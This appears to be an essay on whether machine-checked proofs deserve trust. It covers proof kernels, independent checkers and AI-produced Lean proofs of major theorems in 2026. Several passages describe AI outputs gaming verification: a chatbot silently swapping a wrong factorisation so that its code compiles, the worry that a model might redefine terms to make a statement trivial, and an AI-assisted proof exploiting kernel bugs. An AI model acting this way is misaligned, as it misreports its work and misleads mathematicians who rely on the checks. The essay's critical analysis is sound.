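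The independence of the people testing a machine would matter more than it does in ordinary science. Hardwig observes that a layperson who cannot judge an expert's argument can still object that the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. These objections matter less among experts, who can test the argument itself and find the fault. When no one can check a machine's reasoning, experts are in the layperson's position too, and have to ask who ran the tests, who paid for them and who gains if the program passes.

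## The view that people need only check the checker

In mathematics, experts can avoid having to take a machine's proof on trust, as a layperson would. If the machine writes the proof in a language with exact rules, a program can check it. People then examine the statement of the theorem and the checking program, which are both much shorter than the proof. On this view, human scrutiny survives because people can apply it to these instead of the proof.

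In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl imagines a letter from a stranger in Erode, the Indian city that Srinivasa Ramanujan came from, claiming to contain a proof. She would need hours to work out whether it was brilliant or nonsense. If the stranger had written the proof for a proof assistant, the program could check the logic, and Riehl would only have to understand the terms in the theorem's statement. When Ramanujan's real letter reached G. H. Hardy in 1913, Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood had to work through it themselves.

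The computer scientist Robert Pollack worked out the philosophy behind this view in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997). He starts from a demand Descartes would have recognised, that belief must come from a person's own experience of understanding. He then separates two questions about a file that supposedly proves a famous theorem: whether every step obeys the rules of the logic, and whether the theorem it proves is really the famous one. A program can answer the first question, but only a person can answer the second, because it involves comparing a string of symbols with what people mean. Pollack proposes that readers apply their understanding to the checker once, then let it check proofs that are too long for them.

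### From definitions to a verdict

A proof assistant starts with very little mathematics, so people first have to define their terms in its formal language. To state Fermat's Last Theorem, they need definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers. Users of Lean, the proof assistant for most of the recent machine proofs, have collected thousands of definitions and theorems in a shared library called Mathlib.

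Someone then writes the theorem as a formal statement. Fermat's Last Theorem takes about one line: for every whole number n ≥ 3 and all nonzero whole numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Next, a person or a machine looks for a proof, usually by writing a script of commands called tactics. One tactic might simplify an equation, and another might start an argument by induction. Pollack stresses that the script only tells the program how to construct a proof and is not yet one itself. Running the script produces a proof object, which records every inference explicitly.

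The kernel, a small part of the program, then checks each step of the proof object against the rules, without having to find any of the proof itself. If every step passes and the conclusion matches the formal statement, Lean displays two blue ticks beside the theorem.

Lean's kernel does this with a technique from ordinary programming. Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, so they can reject an instruction to divide a word by 7. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains that in Lean a proposition is also a type, and a proof of it is an item of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the proposition.

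Here is a complete Lean proof that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. P and Q can be any propositions, such as "it is raining" and "it is Tuesday". The symbol ∧ means "and", and h is the name of the assumption that both hold. The conclusion, Q ∧ P, comes just before `:=`.

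The second line is the proof. Under Lean's definition of "and", which *Notes on Lean* reproduces, a proof of P ∧ Q is a pair, with a proof of P on the left and a proof of Q on the right. So `h.right` is a proof of Q and `h.left` is a proof of P. `And.intro` pairs two proofs in the order given. Here it receives `h.right` and then `h.left`, so the result has type Q ∧ P, which is the stated conclusion, and the kernel accepts it.

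If the writer had put `h.left` first, the pair would have had type P ∧ Q, and Lean would have rejected it, though a human reader would probably have accepted it. The kernel uses no information about rain or Tuesdays, and it checks a proof of millions of lines in the same way, though Lean's full rules are much more complicated than this example suggests.

Formal proofs can be readable, too. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that two formal languages, Mizar and Isar, were designed for people to read. He finds that machine proofs tend to have too much detail, whereas human ones have gaps.

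### De Bruijn's criterion

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began Automath, one of the first proof-checking projects, in 1967, separated searching for a proof from checking it. Under what is now called the de Bruijn criterion, a proof assistant should produce complete proofs that can be checked by a program small enough for people to inspect. The program that searches for the proof may then be enormous and full of bugs. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes a definition by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, who add that anyone who doubts the result can run an independent checker on the same proof.

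A proof checker removes the need to trust the search for a proof. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes this in one small system, where the search may take a terrible route and the simplifying command may have a bug, but neither can create a theorem unless the checker accepts the proof. The same applies to a language model that writes proofs. Even if it is opaque and wrong nine times in ten, its failures will waste computing time without adding a false theorem, provided that the checker is sound.

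Some early systems fell far short of the criterion. Pollack recalls J Moore remarking that, for some years, the code of the theorem prover NQTHM was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so a skeptic would have had less to read by checking the proofs directly.

Systems that follow the LCF design, which Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, keep the trusted part small in another way. Only a few functions in the kernel can create an object of type "theorem", and the programming language prevents any other code from doing so. The program can save memory by not storing the whole proof, but if it does, outsiders have no record to recheck.

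The blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) objects that people download and rerun one another's scripts instead of exchanging complete proofs. This is a fair description, but it hardly weakens the criterion, because each rerun rebuilds the proof and the kernel checks it again. Users do lose the protection of a second, independent checker unless someone exports the proof.

De Bruijn expected computer-checked proofs to make referees' work easier. According to *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025), he wrote in 1991 that referees could stop worrying about correctness and "concentrate on whether the paper is interesting and new".

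### The four-colour and Kepler proofs

Two famous proofs showed that the method could handle mathematics that people had struggled to check. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq, in about 60,000 lines. He started from the shorter proof of 1997. He wrote the program that checks configurations inside Coq's logic and proved that every configuration it accepts is reducible. Coq then ran the program as part of checking the proof, an approach Pollack had suggested in 1997. Readers no longer had to trust any special-purpose code, though they still had to trust Coq and the computer.

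In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with his student Samuel Ferguson, in about 300 pages of text and several gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees for *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. The journal published it even though they said they could not check all the calculations.

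Hales wanted more than 99 per cent certainty, so he started a project to formalise the proof. He and 21 collaborators finished in 2014, mostly using the proof assistant HOL Light. One set of calculations took about 5,000 processor-hours. HOL Light's kernel has only about 500 lines of code. Someone who doubts the theorem can read those lines and the formal statement, which is much easier than what the referees had to do.

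In 2020, Peter Scholze asked other mathematicians to formalise one of his own theorems. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that he wanted to convince himself, whereas Hales wanted to convince the world.

Few people had the time for this kind of certainty. In 2005 Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour working week. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) compares this with OpenAI's proof of September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. The human-readable version has 166 pages, and OpenAI needed 17 hours to verify it in Lean. Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, but he is guessing that a research page is 20 times as hard to formalise as a textbook page. At the textbook rate, the figure would be 6,640 hours. Machine hours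 and human hours are not equivalent, but the saving is very large at either rate.

Machines can also formalise work they did not produce. According to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, the start-up Math, Inc. gave its system a paper by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators that solves a 24-dimensional version of Kepler's problem. The system wrote about 120,000 lines of Lean from the paper alone, and the code has since passed verification.

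### Why checking can be cheap

It takes some trial and error to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but one multiplication is enough to check that 83 and 97 work. Many mathematical problems have answers that are easier to check than to find. The same is true of complete formal proofs, because the checker never has to work out what to try next.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers for Lean, shows how much processor time checking takes. In late November 2026, Lean's official kernel took about 34 minutes to check the whole of Mathlib, and the fastest rival took about one minute. The official kernel took about 11 minutes on a test called "navier-stokes-euler", which appears to be OpenAI's proof.

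These programs still go through every step. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a problem where a checker can safely do far less. Suppose a machine claims that the product of two matrices A and B, square tables with n rows and n columns, is a third matrix C. To recompute AB by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test takes these steps instead:

1. Toss a coin n times to make a column r of zeros and ones.
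2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, and compare Cr with A(Br).

If C is correct, the two columns always agree, because A(Br) = (AB)r = Cr. Each round needs at most 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000 that is three million, compared with a billion for the full calculation.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine's answer, C, has 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), while Cr is (41, 94). The mismatch proves that C is wrong. The test also catches the mistake when r is (0, 1), but misses it when r is (1, 0) or (0, 0), because the column with the error is then multiplied by zero. One round therefore catches this error half the time.

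One round catches any false product with probability at least 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The entry in row i of Dr is s + d·rⱼ, where rⱼ is the j-th number in r and s is the contribution of all the other columns. Suppose the coin for rⱼ is tossed last. The entry is then s if rⱼ is 0 and s + d if rⱼ is 1. These cannot both be zero, so at least one result of the toss exposes the error. A false product therefore passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. For n = 1,000, those 20 rounds take 6 per cent as many multiplications as the full calculation.

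Unlike a good track record, Freivalds' guarantee applies to the particular matrix being checked, even if a malicious program produced it. The guarantee limits how often the check would accept a wrong product, but the probability that an accepted product is wrong also depends on how often the machine makes mistakes.

The machine must also be unable to predict r. If it could predict that r would be (1, 0) every time, it could pass the check with any entries in the second column. Pollack makes the same point about probabilistic proofs in general. A written record of the coin tosses convinces nobody, since someone could have faked them. The person has to toss the coins herself or trust whoever did, and she needs to understand the procedure. Pollack considers this similar to his own proposal to believe a proof by believing its checker.

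In 1985 computer scientists extended the idea to conversations, which they called interactive proofs. In one example, a colour-blind checker has two balls that look identical to her, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers would therefore convince her of a difference she can't see. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, showed that such conversations can settle a very wide class of problems, including some with no known short written proof, such as whether one player can force a win in certain board games. Some AI researchers have borrowed the idea for debates between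 models.

Written proofs, by contrast, are poorly suited to spot checks. If one line in a proof of 17 million lines is wrong, someone who reads 20 lines at random has about one chance in 850,000 of landing on it. Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this problem. A theorem from 1992 shows that a prover can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that can be checked by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof. If the statement has no proof of the original length, the checker rejects at least half the time, whatever the prover submits. Roughly speaking, the new form spreads any error so widely that a random sample is likely to hit it. Proof assistants don't work this way, since their kernels can usually read the whole proof. But the theorem shows that a reader with very little time can, in principle, check the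 proofs of a far more powerful machine.

### What the method requires

All of these methods need a precise statement. According to Pollack, the reader must examine the formal statement, every unproved assumption, and every definition the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. She can skip lemmas and definitions that appear only in the proof. In 2026 one of Anthropic's models wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which according to Anthropic has about 13 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a tool called comparator confirmed that the proof establishes the same statement as Mathlib's. A reader can therefore concentrate on Mathlib's version. She should check that it requires a, b and c to be nonzero, because the theorem is false without that condition, as Klowden and Tao (2026) point out in *Mathematical Methods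 and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. For example, 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

The record also has to be complete. Lean lets people leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and a theorem that depends on somebody else's unfinished lemma can still get its blue ticks. Lean's reference manual therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. Only three standard axioms should appear. A gap shows up as an extra one, and so does any calculation that the writer has handed to ordinary compiled code to save time. The kernel accepts the answer to such a calculation without checking it, and external checkers cannot redo it, so readers have to trust the compiled code as people had to trust Appel and Haken's program.

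A complete proof may still be too long for any computer to check. Pollack's example uses the Ackermann function, whose values soon become too large to write down. A checker that tried to verify ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 by calculating ack(100) would never finish. But it is easy to prove that n − n = 0 for every n, and the result follows from that. So whoever writes a proof has to put it in a form that a machine can check.

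Finally, the checker has to be trustworthy even when the prover is not. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For high-risk cases, it tells users to write the statement themselves in a trusted environment and let comparator build the proof in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. Comparator then checks the exported proof outside the sandbox, with Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both. According to the manual, users still have to trust Lean's logic, comparator, the sandbox and their own reading of the statement, and that no bug affects every checker used.

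### Who checks the checker?

A sceptic can say that this only moves the problem. If people cannot trust a program to find a proof, it is not obvious why they should trust another program to check one. And if they use a third program to prove that the second is correct, they need a reason to trust the third.

Pollack answers that the regress can stop with a person who reads the checker. A simple checker is short enough to study like a published proof. Other people can read it, write their own versions and run them on different machines. Pollack thinks a hardware fault is unlikely to make a checker accept a bad proof, and he finds it incredible that independent computers would all make the same mistake, so the main danger is a bug in the checker itself. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis claimed that people have to believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack replies that independent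 checking lets confidence grow gradually, as it does with an ordinary theorem.

Much of this now exists for Lean. The arena compares 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. In November 2026 the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite and accepted all 150 valid ones. Nine of the other checkers accepted at least one invalid proof.

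As with repeated experiments, a second checker helps most if it is independent of the first. If two checkers each have one chance in 1,000 of wrongly accepting a particular bad proof, and their bugs are unrelated, both will accept it about one time in a million. If they share a tenth of their bugs, the figure rises to about one in 10,000. Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the checker Lean4Lean is derived from the official kernel and probably has some of the same bugs.

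A perfect test score is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that such bugs are rare and generally occur where the developer didn't anticipate an error, and so is unlikely to have written a test for it. Lean's kernel is also much longer than HOL Light's 500 lines, which makes it harder to read closely, and people found a bug in it in 2026.

Pollack concedes that his answer is incomplete. A checker runs on a compiler, an operating system and a chip, which are too complex for a reader to understand. Engineers could try to prove them correct, but that proof would be too long to read and would itself need a trusted checker. The hardware is also a physical device, and people know how it behaves only through experiment. So he accepts that belief in machine-checked mathematics depends partly on experience, as Tymoczko had said of the four-colour theorem.

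He finds it odd, though, that people ask more of the machine than of themselves. A mathematician who reads a proof relies on her memory and eyesight, and nobody expects her to explain first how the nervous system works. He seems right that the regress is no worse for machines than for people. Hume's mathematician, who became more confident as his friends approved his proof, also had no final guarantee that it was correct.

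A different gap in the argument seems more serious. Pollack began with the demand that belief come from the reader's own understanding, but the reader ends up understanding the checker. She can see why anything it accepts must follow from the axioms, but not why this theorem is true, just as the child with the calculator can't see why her answer is right. That satisfies the weak demand for reasons very well, probably better than any track record could, but it does not satisfy Descartes or Locke.

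### Claims with no formal statement

The method also has a narrow range, even inside mathematics. Klowden and Tao observe that only part of a mathematical argument fits into formal logic. The rest concerns why the proof's approach works, whether it would work elsewhere and why the result matters. Human authors usually supply some of this, but a machine trained only to satisfy a checker might leave it out. Klowden and Tao call such proofs "odorless" because they lack the "smell" by which experienced mathematicians judge whether an argument is sound before they check it.

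Outside mathematics, people often cannot write the formal statement. To formalize the claim that a drug is safe for children, someone would have to define "safe" by deciding which side effects count and how common they may be, and reasonable doctors would disagree. The argument would also need premises about how children's bodies respond to the drug. A kernel could check that the conclusion follows from these premises, but only trials could show whether they are true.

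Formal methods can be used beyond pure mathematics when people have written the rules. Cook suggests proving that a company's security policies are consistent, or that an automated contract can never create more than a certain liability. Software and computer chips are also natural subjects. But Pollack points out that such a proof is always about a model of the physical world, and no model is complete. Engineers might prove that a car's software applies the brakes within a hundredth of a second whenever the sensor reports an obstacle. The proof would not cover a sensor blocked by snow, and the engineers would have to test the car in winter to discover that problem.

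## Does a computer's certificate establish a theorem that nobody has read?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, the company's language model. He published the proof only as code for the proof assistant Lean, without a paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The next day the communities around Lean and its library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof, although no person had read it through.

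The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for numbers s greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1, and it is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would keep the number of primes up to any given size close to its expected value. Alpöge claimed the same result for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each number is 4 more than the last.

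*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarises what the note discloses about the argument, which builds on a method Sergei Stepanov used to prove a similar statement about curves. Stepanov used polynomials that vanish many times at one point, as (x − 2)³ vanishes three times at 2. Differentiation reveals these repeated zeros, but it does not work on whole numbers such as 7, so Alpöge instead uses a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, including the length of the chain, which grows like √X for a sum over the primes up to X.

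Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he warned that his account of them "might make zero sense". Many reports repeated his statement that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he said the figure had been a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him describing the Lean code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

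Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how to judge such code in a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Before people believe that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it, he wanted them to ask whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks each step.

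### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows the natural numbers a, b and c to be zero, which makes it false. Lean still compiles the definition, because a statement does not have to be true to be defined.

That mistake is fairly safe, since nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone corrected Buzzard's version by adding the condition a > 0, but typed a < 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem would cover no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

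Experts in Lean and number theory have read the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and the definitions behind it. People wrote the statement before the proof existed, as part of a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

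There is also a neat indirect check. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Write σ(n) for the sum of all the numbers that divide n, including n itself. Robin's inequality says that for every n above 5,040,

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n,

where e^γ is about 1.781. For n = 10,080, the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,877. For n = 5,040 itself the inequality fails, with 19,344 against about 19,237. This statement needs no complex numbers and no zeta function, so a reader can check it much more easily. If the formal version of the hypothesis had been accidentally trivial, it would be very surprising to get Robin's inequality out of it.

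Other theorems are much harder to state. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file stating the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to none of the infinite families.

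He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. This is a good argument against a definition that is too narrow. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the statement would be false and a sound checker would reject any proof of it. But the argument does not work against a definition that is too broad, because if one entry on the list accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. To rule this out, somebody has to read the 5,600 lines, which is still far less work than reading the original proof.

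Buzzard was prompted by OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of which came with some Lean code. He counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always stated the main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalisations were unfinished when published.

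The three papers retracted by mid-November, all because of a sign error, had no Lean code. Three out of roughly 400 papers without code is a low figure, but it includes only errors that somebody has noticed.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling the code means running Lean on all the files to see whether it reports an error. This is reproducibility in the narrow sense, and anybody can do it in principle, though it can require a very large computer.

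Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a model had produced in 11 days, according to The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle*. He put the 13 million lines of code in a sandbox, since code written by an AI could in theory delete his files, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. The arrangement was sensible, but it left Buzzard dependent on equipment from the company whose result he was checking, a problem similar to the one Boyle's contemporaries had with air-pumps.

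The Riemann proof takes about 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints a joint statement, dated 21 November, in which the Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, a complete record of the proof that other checkers can read. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files and posted a log of his checks online. A second build inside a sandbox gave an identical export.

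These repetitions make it very unlikely that Alpöge's files were incomplete or that his own computer produced a false result. They do not test the meaning of the theorem or the soundness of Lean.

### Does the code prove that statement?

A file can compile and end with a theorem called "Riemann Hypothesis" without proving the Riemann hypothesis. The author could have redefined the zeta function, or changed what a symbol means, somewhere in the 17 million lines, so that the last line looks right but is actually a statement that is easier to prove. A model trained to produce code that compiles might do this without anybody intending it.

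Buzzard recommends the program comparator for this question. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote the statement in a new file that imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could affect its meaning. Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, both found this statement identical to the theorem in the export, including the definitions it depends on. The Mathlib files in the archive also matched the official ones byte for byte. The five main theorems, including four about Dirichlet L-functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

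So the certificate covers the theorem, but not necessarily the argument in a paper that accompanies the code. People may assume it covers both, which was wrong for OpenAI's most famous proof.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and the Navier–Stokes code

One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced on 8 September that its AI agents had found a case where this happens. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) points out that the company made the announcement on a call with reporters, whereas Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were disputing the credit, had published Lean code for their own related results.

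OpenAI then released its 166-page paper and Lean code. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was technically correct but found the paper very hard to read.

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argued that the code does not verify the paper. They illustrated the general problem with an invented example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem, which is true, is that p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a bad proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean. The code it returned compiles, but the chatbot had silently replaced the wrong factorisation with the right one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the successful check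 did not verify the argument they had submitted.

They then looked for such changes in OpenAI's work by comparing estimates in the paper with the closest theorems in a fixed version of the code. They did this both with GPT-6 Astra and by hand, and they describe two mismatches in detail.

The first difference is in a lemma about a function F and the solution φ of an equation that has F on its right-hand side. The paper claims that bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 give bounds on the derivatives of φ up to order m. The Lean theorem needs bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so it proves less. The orders differ because each version sums a series over pairs of whole numbers, and a pair at distance r from the origin contributes about 1/r³ in the paper but about 1/r⁴ in the code.

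This mismatch is no reason to think that the paper is wrong. The number of pairs at distance about r grows in proportion to r, so the paper's series behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The paper's stronger estimate may well be correct, but Lean did not check it.

The second mismatch is more fundamental, because the code contains a somewhat different proof from the paper's. At one point the proof has to limit the effect of pressure on the difference between two solutions. The paper's bound depends only on the size of that difference within a certain region. The code's bound also depends on how steeply the difference varies there, and the code derives it by another method, without using a published theorem that the paper cites.

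Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written argument is correct. They conclude that the paper needs ordinary peer review. This seems right, and it matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse one of its lemmas. OpenAI describes its code repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. That is accurate for the main theorem, but a reader could easily take it to cover every numbered estimate.

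They also argue that no program could translate all mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop). This objection is much weaker in practice, because it only rules out a method that always works. People can still compare a particular paper with a particular file, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

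Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge avoided this trap by releasing no written proof. But the trap will return as soon as people write one.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

If Lean's kernel has a soundness bug, it can accept a proof of a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. In the summer of 2026, people found several such bugs, partly with AI's help.

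Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. Lean's release note plays down the danger because the trick needs a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and comparator protects its users from that.

The next bug, a worse one, came to light through a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's disproof had no gaps marked "sorry", but it was invalid. The kernel skipped part of its type check in certain nested definitions, and his code exploited this.

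A discussion post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' 1 August account of the bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. According to Lean's note on the new version, the bug worked even against comparator.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, also accepted the disproof, even though it did not have the first bug. Kumar had found an unrelated bug in nanoda and built his proof to exploit both bugs.

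The argument that two checkers with unrelated bugs will almost never accept the same bad proof holds only for accidental mistakes. If someone designs a proof to exploit a known bug in each checker, both will almost certainly accept it. Checkers can also share a bug. Lean's developers later fixed another kernel bug whose false proof nanoda also accepted, though they believe that a third checker, lean4lean, does not have it.

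So people already had good reason to use many checkers before the Riemann proof. By 22 November, four kernels besides Lean's own had accepted the full export. HeadTopics reports that nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three. Lean4lean at first reached its step limit on five files, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Those proofs do not cover the hardware, but they address the worry that all the checkers share a flaw in Lean's logic.

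Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. The Collatz affair makes this less reassuring, because it showed that a proof can exploit several bugs at once. Such an exploit would still be strange here, since Gopinathan needed only a small file to derive a contradiction, and someone who can do that doesn't need 17 million lines of number theory. An exploit could be hidden in one of the roughly 819,000 lemmas, but it would have to get past five kernels, two of which have correctness proofs.

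The certificate was not quite complete when the communities issued it. Their statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. According to Maier, that kernel had accepted every file separately by the morning of 22 November, but its runs over the complete export had not finished. The kernel stages of the official comparator run, which Buzzard was waiting for, had not finished either. The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) also describes the full kernel check as still running that day. No check had failed, and the other kernels' results make a later failure unlikely. But an announcement that the proof had met all of Buzzard's criteria should have waited until the tools he had named had finished.

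### How much of the length was necessary?

Most of the original code, which a person would need about sixteen years to read, turned out to be unnecessary.

Volunteers who tried to shorten the proof made little progress at first. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports one project's finding that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the proof and the rest builds the tools it uses. Deleting code that the main theorems never use would have saved only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

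On 25 November, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published two new versions, which Claude had written under their direction. One, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, and the other has about 76,000. Sernau says he expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across the old file boundaries, and repackaged the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. An ordinary 12-core machine can build the new versions in one or two hours.

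The short version would take 26 working days to read at ten seconds a line. Nobody could really follow advanced number theory at that speed, but the obstacle is now mostly difficulty. The proof is short enough for a person to read, and a team of specialists could divide it up.

The rewriting is also some new evidence that the theorem is correct. If the original had depended on a kernel bug, the new versions would have had to use the same trick to exploit it, or a different one. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the short version on 26 November and that his tools found no errors. Sutherland's checks also succeeded. However, the same model wrote the old and new versions, so this evidence is weaker than a proof from a separate group would be.

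As of late November, no mathematician had read even the short version in full. Rubinstein was writing an account of the ideas with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November had 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. If he finishes it, people will have to ask whether his argument is the one that Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues asked the same question for Navier–Stokes.

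On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI and claimed the same generalised result. Torres notes that Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, AI models had helped several readers find problems, which they reported to Vakil. Masullo's proof was readable but apparently flawed, while the proof Alpöge announced had passed every completed check although nobody could explain it.

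### What would settle it?

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether the Riemann Hypothesis counts as solved for its prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and reports that any award will have to wait until formal verification is complete. By December no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

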